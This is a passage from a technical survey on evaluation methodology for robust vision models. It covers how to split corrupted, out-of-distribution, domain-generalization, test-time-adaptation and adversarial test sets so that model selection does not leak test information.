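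All 19 types damage the same photographs, so this arrangement separates corruption types but not photographs. To separate both in CIFAR-10-C, a researcher can divide the photographs and the corruption types independently and keep two of the four resulting blocks:

| | 4 validation types | 15 test types |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 validation photographs | 40,000 images for making choices | 150,000 images, unused |
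| 8,000 test photographs | 160,000 images, unused | 600,000 images for the reported score |

All five strengths of a type stay together, because fog at strength three looks much like fog at strength four. The price is that about a third of the images go unused. They can still help to explain the result once it is final. If a network does well on the test photographs under the validation types and badly on the same photographs under the test types, new photographs are not the problem. (Some types are simply harder than others, so an untuned network should go through the same comparison.)

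The official validation types may be too close to the test types. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on images with speckle noise, one of the validation types. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 46.4%, higher than nearly all earlier methods designed to improve robustness to corruptions. Three of the 15 test types are also noise, so some of that gain probably comes from resemblance, though perhaps not all of it. When they trained on Gaussian noise instead, accuracy on the 12 types that are not noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

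Training images can still resemble the test corruptions even when those exact corruptions are excluded from training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, studied data augmentation, the random alteration of training images to make a network more robust. One common augmentation lays shifted copies of a photograph over each other. The result looks like a blur, and networks trained this way did much better on motion blur without training on it.

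To measure the resemblance, they described each transformation t by f(t), the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption type is then

d = min ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖,

where a runs over a large sample of the method's alterations and f̄(c) is the average over the corruption. They used the nearest alteration rather than the average one because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. They then tried all 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6.

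This raised the possibility that well-known augmentation methods had been fitted to ImageNet-C, if only by accident. So Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that looked least like the old ones. They adjusted the strengths so that a network with only standard augmentation did about equally badly on both sets, and fixed the selection before looking at any results for the augmentation methods. All of the methods did worse on the new set:

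| Method (ResNet-50) | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | +0.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | +3.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | +7.3 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8% | 53.9% | +5.1 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | +4.4 |
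| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | +7.3 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image, and AugMix mixes chains of simple alterations. On ImageNet-C, both improved on standard augmentation by almost nine points. On the new corruptions, AugMix's advantage fell to 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian's to 1.1, which put Patch Gaussian last among the seven methods.

The new corruptions do not seem to be harder for robust networks in general. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as more training data or a different architecture, and found no consistent drop. But ten corruption types are also a small sample. If two of the ten were removed, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for standard augmentation. Results on the new set show that the old ranking depended on the choice of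 corruptions, but the new ranking may depend on it almost as much.

Mintun and colleagues suggest treating robustness as a second learning problem, in which the augmentations are the training examples and the corruption types are the test examples. On this view, ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples, however many photographs it contains. They call for validation types that are unlike the test types and criticize the four official validation types for being too similar. Holding out a whole family, such as blur, would be stricter, but similar corruptions can still end up on both sides of the split because the family names are not a reliable guide to similarity. In their measurements, glass blur behaved more like noise, probably because it shuffles pixels at random.

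A corruption can also leak in through the original training data. LAION, a huge public collection of captioned images from the web, contains many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Even if a researcher keeps fog out of every tuning decision, the network may have been trained on foggy images. Li and colleagues therefore argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer OOD for networks trained on web images.

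The paper that introduced LAION-C offers three kinds of evidence. A search of LAION for the names of the corruptions turned up pictures much like those in ImageNet-C. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares two image collections by the features a network extracts from them, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C. The 58 models tested scored well on ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C were lower and varied more.

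LAION-C applies six distortions at five strengths to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad classes, giving 131,040 images. The distortions are deliberately odd. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers.

The low scores are the weakest of the three arguments, because a distortion can be hard without being unfamiliar. Li and colleagues set the distortion strengths so that either people or a standard network would be guessing at the top level. They also concede that rigorously measuring how OOD a test set is would require precise definitions of the training and test domains. Still, the best networks matched or beat the best of 19 human observers on most of the distortions, which suggests that networks have become better at handling unfamiliar damage and have not merely seen more of the familiar kind. The set stays useful only while nobody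 trains on it, and Li and colleagues ask others not to, except for analysis.

### Whole datasets

For a detector, the strictest of these splits keeps a whole dataset on one side. Validating on held-out images from a dataset rules out the possibility that the detector has only memorised images, but Lee and Kang (2026) point out in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* that it may still have learned to recognise that dataset.

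Testing on OOD data assumes that the outliers are outliers. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of 12 datasets that researchers use as OOD data for ImageNet. It counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

| Dataset | Share of images with ID objects |
|---|---|
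| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy part | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard part | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With 400 images the standard error is about 2.5 points, so Places and Species are almost certainly more than half ID by this definition. Some of the contamination comes from overlapping labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. The rest is incidental, as when a picture filed under "striped" in Textures shows a zebra. A definition based only on the main object would exclude some of the incidental cases, but not the hayfields.

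No split can fix this, because both portions contain the same mistakes. Bitterwolf and colleagues count ID as the positive class, so a false positive is a supposed outlier that the detector accepts. A perfect detector whose threshold accepts 95% of ID images would correctly accept 95% of the 59.5% of Places images that are really ID, and its reported false-positive rate would be about 57%. A researcher who tuned on half of Places would tend to choose settings that overlook background objects, and those settings would also score well on the other half.

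Contamination lowers the scores of good detectors most. In one example, a strong network recognised oranges behind a flying fox, a kind of bat that ImageNet lacks, and its confident answer counted as an error. A weaker network missed the oranges, mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and got credit for rejecting the picture. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the in-distribution images from their sample of Species, the false-positive rate fell by 25.6 points for a simple confidence score and by 33.2 points for a detector based on distances between features, so contamination had distorted the comparison between the two by more than seven points.

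To fix this, they built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked each image themselves. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also describes a larger hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes.

An automatic score is a poor substitute for checking images by hand. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), a similarity score with a threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet pictures also accepted 93.7% to 99.3% of the supposed outliers from older test sets, which include iNaturalist, Places and Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked the iNaturalist plants by hand and found in-distribution objects in only 2.5% of them. Most of the plants that such a score accepts are therefore errors, and the score can't be used to separate them from real contamination.

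Datasets with different names can also share photographs. Of NINCO's 64 classes, 35 come from Species and three from Places. A researcher who tunes a detector on Species and reports results on NINCO may have some of the same photographs in both portions, and should compare the files before treating the two datasets as separate sources.

### What changes when the split is redrawn?

Even a sensible split is only one of many possible splits. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) changed one detail of an experiment at a time and measured the effect on seven detectors. They used either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data and took outliers from the other CIFAR set or from SVHN, a set of street-level photos of house numbers.

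| Detail changed | Effect on classification accuracy | Effect on the detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Which OOD images are in the sample | None | AUROC has a standard deviation below 0.3 points; 26 of 28 ranks never change |
| Random seed for training | Standard deviation about 0.3 points | One detector's AUROC varies by 50 points |
| Division of ID images into training and test | Standard deviation up to 0.5 points | Four different detectors can come first on SVHN |
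| Version of the ResNet architecture | 92.9% to 94.5% | One detector's AUROC runs from 70.1% to 89.0% |
| Epoch at which training stops | Almost none | Ranking changes on SVHN, not on the CIFAR sets |
| Augmentation | Large | AUROC often varies by more than 20 points |

Redrawing the OOD sample hardly matters because the network stays the same and 10,000 images are enough to measure it well. All the other changes produce a new network. Two networks can classify known images equally well but represent them differently, and many detectors depend on that representation. The detector with the 50-point range, which measures the distance to the nearest training images, could be the best or the worst of the seven depending on the seed.

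An error bar computed only by resampling the test images therefore omits most of the uncertainty. Szyc and colleagues recommend reporting these details and averaging over them, which requires training the network several times. Their results also suggest that careful splitting has limits, since leading detectors often differ by only a point or two.

Redrawing the classes also has a large effect. Some studies randomly divide the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, repeat this five times and average the results. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) runs 1,000 such simulations for each method, then repeatedly draws five per method and records which method wins. On Tiny ImageNet, every method, including the simple baseline, had more than a 15% chance of winning by one common score.

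## Which data may choose a model meant for a new domain?

Researchers in domain generalization train a network on labelled data from several domains and test it on a domain not used in training. PACS, a popular dataset, has 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A typical experiment trains on the first three styles and tests on the sketches. The researchers still have to choose hyperparameters and a checkpoint. Labelled sketches would be the most informative validation data for these choices, but the experiment is supposed to withhold them.

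*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that some papers in the field never explained how they selected their models, so they may have used the test domain. It recommends treating the selection rule as part of the method and calls a method without one incomplete. To compare methods on equal terms, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed that initially included nine training methods, seven image datasets and three selection rules.

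### The three rules of DomainBed

DomainBed splits the images of every domain 80/20 and uses the smaller parts only for making choices. For each method and each hidden domain, it tries 20 random hyperparameter settings. With the sketches hidden, the rules work like this:

1. Training-domain validation trains one network per setting on photographs, paintings and cartoons. It pools the smaller parts of those three domains and keeps the network with the highest accuracy on the pool.
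2. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains three networks per setting, each without one of the three training domains, and tests each network on the domain it missed. It takes the setting with the best average and trains a new network with it on all three domains.
3. Oracle selection trains one network per setting on all three domains and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the smaller part of the sketches.

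The first rule, ID validation, makes sense if the sketches are similar enough to the training domains. The second, held-out-source validation, assumes that domains are like random draws from a larger population, so that success on one unseen domain predicts success on the next, but here the sample contains only three training domains. The first and third rules need 20 networks, and the second needs 60 plus the final one.

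Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject oracle selection as a benchmarking method because a real user has no labels from the new domain. They allow it temporarily for methods that still lack a selection rule, if researchers label the results as oracle results and limit access to the test domain. Without a limit, a researcher could train on the test domain data. DomainBed allows 20 queries per method, one for each hyperparameter setting. Every query uses the network from the last training step, so the oracle cannot pick an earlier checkpoint.

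The resulting score can be too high because the choice used labels from the test distribution. It can also be too low, because a search of 20 settings may miss good ones and the ban on early stopping can lower the score. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different locations, oracle selection raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 47.2% to 52.7%. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of household and office objects in four styles, it gave 67.1%, compared with 67.5% for training-domain validation, a difference within the margin of error.

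### How specialised methods compare with ordinary training

The baseline in DomainBed is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the training images and minimises the average error without regard to domain. The other eight methods use the domain labels. CORAL, for example, makes the mean and covariance of the network's features match across domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and splits, which meant training 45,900 networks. Average accuracy over the seven datasets was as follows for six of the nine methods:

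| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave one domain out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule. With training-domain validation, ERM also beat the best published averages on four datasets, including PACS, where it reached 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and say that rival methods might benefit from the same changes. Some earlier methods may have beaten ERM only because the baseline was badly tuned.

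The choice of rule changed the ranking, moving IRM from eighth of nine under training-domain validation to second under oracle selection. Colored MNIST accounts for the whole rise. Over the other six datasets, IRM trailed ERM by 1.1 points under training-domain validation and by 1.8 under the oracle. Colored MNIST also explains most of the low scores in the middle column. Leaving one domain out lowers ERM's score by 3.2 points compared with training-domain validation, but by only 0.8 when Colored MNIST is excluded.

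### Why ID validation can reward the wrong cue

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in red or green, which the network has to sort into two classes. The shape of the digit gives the right class in 75% of images, because the dataset's designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The colour gives the right class in 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

Suppose the third domain is hidden. In the two training domains, a network that relies on colour averages 85% accuracy and one that relies on shape averages 75%. The validation data come from the same two domains, so training-domain validation selects the colour network. In the hidden domain, that network scores 10%, while the shape network would score 75%.

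| Method and rule | Colour right in 90% | Colour right in 80% | Colour right in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training-domain validation | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% |
| ERM, leave one domain out | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% |
| ERM, oracle | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% |
| IRM, training-domain validation | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% |
| IRM, leave one domain out | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% |
| IRM, oracle | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% |

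Each column gives accuracy with that domain hidden. IRM can find the shape, but only a researcher with labels from the hidden domain could tell which of the 20 networks had found it.

Leaving one domain out fails in a different way. If the 90% domain is hidden, one network trains on the 80% domain and is tested on the 10% domain, and another does the reverse. The first scores 10% if it learns colour, and the second scores 20% if it learns the reversed colour. A setting that learns colour well therefore averages 15%, while one that learns nothing averages 50% and is chosen. This probably explains why so many scores under this rule are close to guessing.

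Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) found the same failure in time series with *WOODS*, a collection of ten datasets. In one of its three artificial datasets, each signal has a low-frequency and a high-frequency component. The high frequency indicates the right class 75% of the time in both training and test, while the low frequency does so 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% in the test. The other two are short videos of coloured digits. Under training-domain validation, all nine methods scored between 9% and 11% on all three datasets. With oracle selection, ERM scored 12.1% on the signals, IRM 58.8%, and VREx, a method that evens out the error across domains, 63.7%.

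These gains are smaller than they look, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. Neither IRM nor VREx exceeded 53% on the videos, even with oracle selection. On the five real datasets where the test domain was new, IRM averaged 62.6% and VREx 59.6% under training-domain validation, compared with 66.4% for ERM. A method that does best on an artificial dataset under oracle selection may therefore not help with real data such as sleep recordings or sign language.

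Gagnon-Audet and colleagues also found that the DomainBed oracle suits artificial datasets better than real ones. Networks pick up an easy misleading cue early in training, so a checkpoint chosen on the training domains tends to be an early one that relies on the cue. The DomainBed oracle avoids this by taking the last checkpoint. On real data, nobody knows in advance how long to train, and the last checkpoint has often overfitted. For real datasets they therefore use what they call oracle train-domain validation. They choose the checkpoint in each training run on the training domains, then use the test domain to choose among the 20 runs, which still takes 20 queries. ERM averaged 68.3% with this rule on the five real datasets, 1.9 points more than with ID validation alone.

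A limit on queries to the test domain does not restrict the use of what a researcher already knows about it. Someone who narrows the search to hyperparameter values that worked on that domain last year has used its data before making the first official query. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues advise search ranges wide enough to cover all plausible values.

### Validating on a domain of its own

Held-out-source validation takes less compute when a single shifted domain is reserved for making choices, as in most WILDS datasets, because only one network is needed per setting. The tumour slides, for instance, come from five hospitals, with three used for training, one for validation and one for the test. The drawback is that the validation domain could have been used for training.

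Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared this arrangement with training-domain validation. They used the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients in the United States to predict who would die in hospital. They trained on patients from three domains (the Midwest, West and Northeast), tested on patients from the South, and validated on patients from hospitals with no recorded region.

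They then added a false cue, a copy of the correct answer with some of the entries flipped. In the strongest version, they flipped 0%, 10% and 20% of entries in the three training regions, 50% in the validation domain and 90% in the South. At 50% the cue carries no information, so a network gains nothing on the validation domain by relying on it. The AUROC in the South, here for telling patients who died from those who survived, was as follows:

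| Average share flipped in training | ERM, training domains | ERM, validation domain | IRM, training domains | IRM, validation domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.678 | 0.347 | 0.733 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.697 | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.868 |

With the strongest cue, the choice of validation data mattered far more than the choice of method. All eight methods scored below 0.5, worse than guessing, when Zhang and colleagues selected models using data from the training domains, and all eight scored above 0.6 when they used data from the separate domain. The advantage of using the separate domain shrank or disappeared with weaker cues.

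The experiment favours the separate domain because Zhang and colleagues deliberately set its cue between those of training and test. On chest X-rays without an added cue, selecting models on a separate hospital's images did not help ERM. Its AUROC for eight diagnoses was 0.845, against 0.862 when selecting on the training hospitals' images, and for pneumonia alone it was 0.697 against 0.718. A validation domain helps if the same false cue fails there and in the test domain, but a researcher who does not know what will change cannot be sure of picking such a domain.

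It is sometimes possible to break the cue without a new domain. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, rebalance the validation portion of the training domains in three steps:

1. They train an auxiliary network to tell which training domain an image comes from, given the image and its class. In Colored MNIST the useful clue is colour, because the link between colour and class differs between domains.
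2. For each validation image, they look for an image of the other class that has nearly the same clue, such as another red digit, and add the pair to a new validation set.
3. They choose settings and checkpoints on this new set, in which colour no longer reveals the class.

The procedure uses no data from the test domain. In the hardest domain of Colored MNIST, balanced validation alone raised the accuracy of ERM from 10.0% to 30.7%, of IRM from 10.2% to 40.1% and of VREx from 10.2% to 49.9%. These figures are still no better than guessing. Accuracy reached 66% to 70%, close to the ceiling of 75%, only when Li and colleagues balanced the training images as well, because selection can find a good network only if training has produced one. The procedure also depends on the cue differing in strength between training domains. If colour predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in both, nothing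 would train the auxiliary network to detect it.

### One setting for several test domains

DomainBed repeats the hyperparameter search for every held-out domain, so a method can use different settings for sketches and cartoons. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that a user wants one network that works on many new domains. They also argue that using a single test domain makes it easier to benefit from looking at the test data.

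To measure that gain, they compare ID selection, which uses validation data from the training domains, with oracle selection, which uses the test images themselves. They call the difference in test accuracy leakage. They then require one setting to be used for K test domains at once, for K from 1 to 3. The experiments use two large datasets with six domains each: DomainNet, which has pictures in different styles, and NICO++, which has photographs against different backgrounds. On each dataset, they train on three domains and test on the other three.

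| Test domains | Gap, K = 1 | Gap, K = 2 | Gap, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The last row shows how this happens. When each domain has its own setting, autumn, rock and dim reach 79.44%, 79.58% and 72.58%. The best single setting for all three gives the same results for autumn and rock but only 71.42% for dim, so the average falls from 77.20% to 76.81%. ID selection gives an average of 76.71%.

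The gap could not have grown. If a(d, h) is the accuracy on domain d with setting h, then

max over h of [average over d of a(d, h)] ≤ average over d of [max over h of a(d, h)],

because a common setting can at best equal each domain's own favourite. The experiment therefore mainly shows how large the reduction is, which ranges from 35% to 79% with three test domains. The gaps were small to begin with, at most 1.26 points, although differences between leading methods are often no larger. A small gap also doesn't prove that a comparison is clean, because a setting fitted to three test domains is still fitted to them.

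### Pretrained weights as a second source of leakage

Most networks in these experiments start from weights pretrained on ImageNet with its labels. Yu and colleagues argue that this also leaks information, since many test domains consist of photographs similar to ImageNet's. On Office-Home, training only the last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged, gave 67.9% on new domains, while training the whole network gave 65.5%. Since adjusting the whole network to the training domains lowered the score, most of the score probably comes from ImageNet. The order reversed with weights from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels: training only the last layer gave 43.4%, and training the whole network gave 57.3%.

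They therefore recommend comparing methods on several test domains, starting from self-supervised or random weights. They also reran ten methods with self-supervised weights, using pairs of test domains for DomainNet and NICO++. With a ResNet-50, RSC rose from seventh to second, while Fishr fell from third to eighth and SagNet from fourth to ninth. SWAD, which averages weights from many training steps, stayed first.

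These changes are weak evidence about the effect of the number of test domains, because the starting weights changed at the same time and three of the five datasets still had one test domain. Some ranks are also fragile. In the second new ranking, which uses a vision transformer, second and seventh place are 0.4 points apart. A better argument for the new weights is that they give rankings closer to those of networks trained from scratch. The rank correlation is 0.58 for the ResNet-50 and 0.60 for the transformer, compared with 0.26 for the old ranking.

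A user who simply wants the best result should do the opposite, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and start from the strongest weights available. Li and colleagues tested two large pretrained models, CLIP and EVA, by training only a last layer on top of them:

| Model | PACS | Office-Home | Colored MNIST | CelebA, hat and beard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ERM | 85.5% | 66.5% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
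| CLIP (ViT-L) | 98.4% | 88.3% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| EVA (1 billion weights) | 98.7% | 90.7% | 51.3% | 53.6% |

In the last dataset, the network has to detect beards in photographs of celebrities, and the misleading cue is a hat. Large-scale pretraining nearly solved the change of style in PACS but hardly helped against misleading cues. However good the features are, a last layer trained on data where the cue predicts the label will use the cue. The experiment dates from 2022, and newer models may behave differently, especially if the whole network is trained. But PACS can no longer separate strong models, and the dispute over selection rules matters most for misleading cues, where pretraining helped least.

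### Networks that adapt during the test

Test-time adaptation changes the network while it is processing the test inputs. TENT, for instance, adjusts the network's normalisation layers on each batch of unlabelled images to make its predictions more confident. The task allows a method to use the test images but not their labels, and the method is scored on those same images. There is no natural validation set, yet the results depend heavily on hyperparameters such as the learning rate.

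*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares ten such methods and lists the choice of hyperparameters as the first of three common pitfalls. Zhao, Liu and colleagues attribute this pitfall to "online batch dependency", in which batches arrive one after another and each update changes the network that processes the next batch. A learning rate that looks good after 50 batches may ruin the network by the thousandth. The other two pitfalls are that the benefit of adaptation depends on the quality of the original network, and that existing methods fail on some kinds of shift even under the best conditions.

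Zhao and colleagues made their comparison with oracle selection. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tested what happens without it. They ran seven methods on five datasets, with eight combinations of learning rate and momentum for most methods and eight more for two methods with extra settings. They then chose among the combinations with several rules that need no test labels:

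- Source accuracy tests the adapted network on labelled images from the original training distribution.
- Cross-dataset accuracy takes the combination that worked best on another shifted dataset. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) had proposed a version of this, with the validation corruptions of ImageNet-C as the tuning data.
- Entropy prefers the network with the most confident predictions on the test images.
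- Consistency prefers the network whose predictions change least when the images are slightly altered.
- Neighbourhood density prefers the network whose features group together images with similar predictions.

They also tried a rule with a little supervision, which uses the labels of 100 random test images. Four of the methods gave these accuracies on ImageNet-C, where the network scores 18.0% without adaptation:

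| Method | Source accuracy | Tuned on CIFAR-100-C | Entropy | Consistency | 100 labels | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 28.9% | 14.6% | 2.0% | 23.4% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| AdaContrast | 33.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 3.9% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| TENT | 28.0% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 29.8% | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| MEMO | 24.2% | 23.9% | 22.6% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% |

EATA is best with oracle selection but does worse than TENT under two of the four label-free rules shown. Across all five datasets, EATA ranks second and TENT sixth with oracle selection, but TENT beats EATA under four of the five label-free rules. MEMO's results hardly depend on the rule because it resets the network after every image and so cannot accumulate mistakes, but it is about ten times slower.

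Entropy fails as a selection rule for TENT and EATA because those methods already minimise it. The entropy of a prediction with class probabilities pᵢ is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. A network that calls every picture an apple with complete certainty has entropy zero, the best possible value, but is right on only 1% of a balanced set with 100 classes. Similarly, consistency fails as a selection rule for AdaContrast, which trains for consistency. Cygert and colleagues conclude that the selection rule should measure something other than the method's own objective. If no labels are available, they suggest consistency for methods that minimise entropy and neighbourhood density for methods that train for consistency.

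Cross-dataset tuning worked much better in the other direction. For TENT, EATA and AdaContrast, settings tuned on ImageNet-C matched the oracle on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The same ResNet-50 works for both datasets, but the CIFAR images need a different network, so settings may transfer more easily between kinds of shift than between networks.

With 100 labels, the chosen settings were usually within one point of the oracle. So few images can be enough because luck that affects all the settings equally does not change the choice, and the settings that most need rejecting are off by tens of points. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation by Synergizing Active Learning and Model Selection* builds a method on this idea. People label a few selected images from the stream, and the method uses those labels to choose the hyperparameters.

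Even a well-chosen setting may stop working on a longer test stream. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the test stream ten times, the accuracy of TENT with cross-dataset tuning fell to 28.7% on CIFAR-100-C, while the oracle setting gave 60.4%. AdaContrast, with settings chosen by neighbourhood density, fell to 7.4% on ImageNet-R. They recommend that papers state their selection rule and test on long streams and on streams where images of one class arrive together.

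The comparison should include the option of leaving the network unadapted. On DomainNet-126, a cleaned subset of DomainNet, the unadapted network scored 54.7%. Even with oracle selection, six of the seven methods scored lower, while AdaContrast scored 56.5%.

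## How are adversarial test sets divided?

Researchers seldom have a fixed set of adversarial images to divide, so they divide the clean photographs and run the attack separately on each network they test. Unlike foggy photographs, adversarial images usually don't exist until someone chooses a network to test. An attacker computes them from that network's weights, and another network may classify the same images correctly.

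### Fixed images and fresh attacks

Suppose a researcher compares networks A and B on 1,000 photographs. With fresh attacks, the researcher alters the photographs once using A's gradients to test A, and once using B's gradients to test B. The limit on the size of the change is the same for both, but the altered images differ. The results estimate how well each network withstands an attacker who knows its weights.

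With a fixed set, the researcher alters the photographs once, using a third network C, and tests A and B on the same altered images. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat. However, it measures resistance to an attacker who has no access to the internals of A or B and hopes that images that fool C will fool them too. The scores depend on the choice of C. If the set contains only images that fool C, then C scores zero, and networks similar to C will tend to score badly.

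Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples made against networks trained to resist attacks transfer poorly to ordinary networks. In their comparison, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 94.8% of clean images correctly, but none when a fresh attack was run against it. The same network might look fairly safe if it were tested on a fixed set of examples made with a network trained to resist attacks.

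A fixed set of adversarial images can be divided like a set of corrupted photographs, by keeping all versions of a photograph in the same part. A stricter split also holds out every image made with one of the source networks. With fresh attacks, only the clean photographs need to be divided, since each altered version stays with its original.

### Tuning the attack and tuning the defence

Tuning on test data usually makes a score unreliable, but an attack on single images is an exception. Let Δ be the set of permitted alterations. The robust accuracy of a network f on n test images is

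R = (1/n) Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the network gives the right label and 0 if not. An actual attack finds one permitted alteration δᵢ for each image, and the measured accuracy is

M = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ].

No term of M can be smaller than the matching term of R, so M ≥ R for every attack. A researcher can therefore try 50 step sizes on the test images and count the network as failing on an image if any of the 50 works. Anyone can check a successful attack by feeding the resulting image to the network. A stronger attack brings M closer to R but can't push it below R.

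This protection disappears when a researcher tries 50 versions of a defence on the test images and reports the highest M. Part of the best version's lead is luck on those images, as when tuning any other hyperparameter. The researcher is also more likely to pick a version on which the attack happens to fail. Suppose one version has a true robust accuracy of 50% and scores 52% under the attack, while another has a true robust accuracy of 40% but scores 60% because it disrupts the attack. The researcher will choose the second version, although it is weaker, and more test images would not help.

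A network can disrupt an attack without becoming any more robust. If z is the list of scores a network gives to the classes, multiplying z by 1,000 leaves every predicted label unchanged but pushes the probability p of the predicted class towards 1. The usual attack follows the gradient of the error −log p. This gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found one CIFAR-10 network whose gradients vanished in this way. Its accuracy was 81.3% on clean images and 79.7% under an attack using the usual error, but adding three other attacks reduced it to 40.2%.

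The argument that a stronger attack can only improve the estimate assumes a separate alteration for every image. Some attackers want one pattern that works on most images, such as a sticker to hold in front of a camera. The minimum then moves outside the sum:

U = min over δ in Δ of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ].

The attacker now fits the pattern δ to these n images, so on average δ will fool the network on a smaller share of new images. If 50 patterns each reduce the network's true accuracy to 50%, and their errors on 1,000 images are independent, the pattern that looks most harmful will reduce accuracy to 46.4% on those images but only to 50% on new ones. The researcher should compute the pattern on one set of images and test it on another.

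Networks with random components are another exception. If an attacker keeps trying, such a network may eventually give a wrong answer by chance, even for an image it nearly always gets right. Croce and Hein therefore judge attacks on these networks by their average result over five runs.

Comparing attacks with each other requires testing them on held-out networks. Croce and colleagues warn that researchers have tested new attacks so often on the same two defended networks that some attacks may have overfitted to them. On one of those networks, the two best attacks differ by 0.03 points.

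### Choosing a checkpoint

Adversarial training, the standard defence, attacks the training images at every step and adjusts the weights to classify the attacked versions correctly. Ordinary networks can usually keep training without getting worse on new images. Rice and colleagues showed that adversarially trained networks get worse if they train too long, and called this robust overfitting. Robust error, the share of images misclassified under attack, drops just after the first cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. It then rises on test images while it continues to fall on training images.

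| Data and largest permitted change | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 per pixel value | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, total length 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 62.7% | 85.5% |

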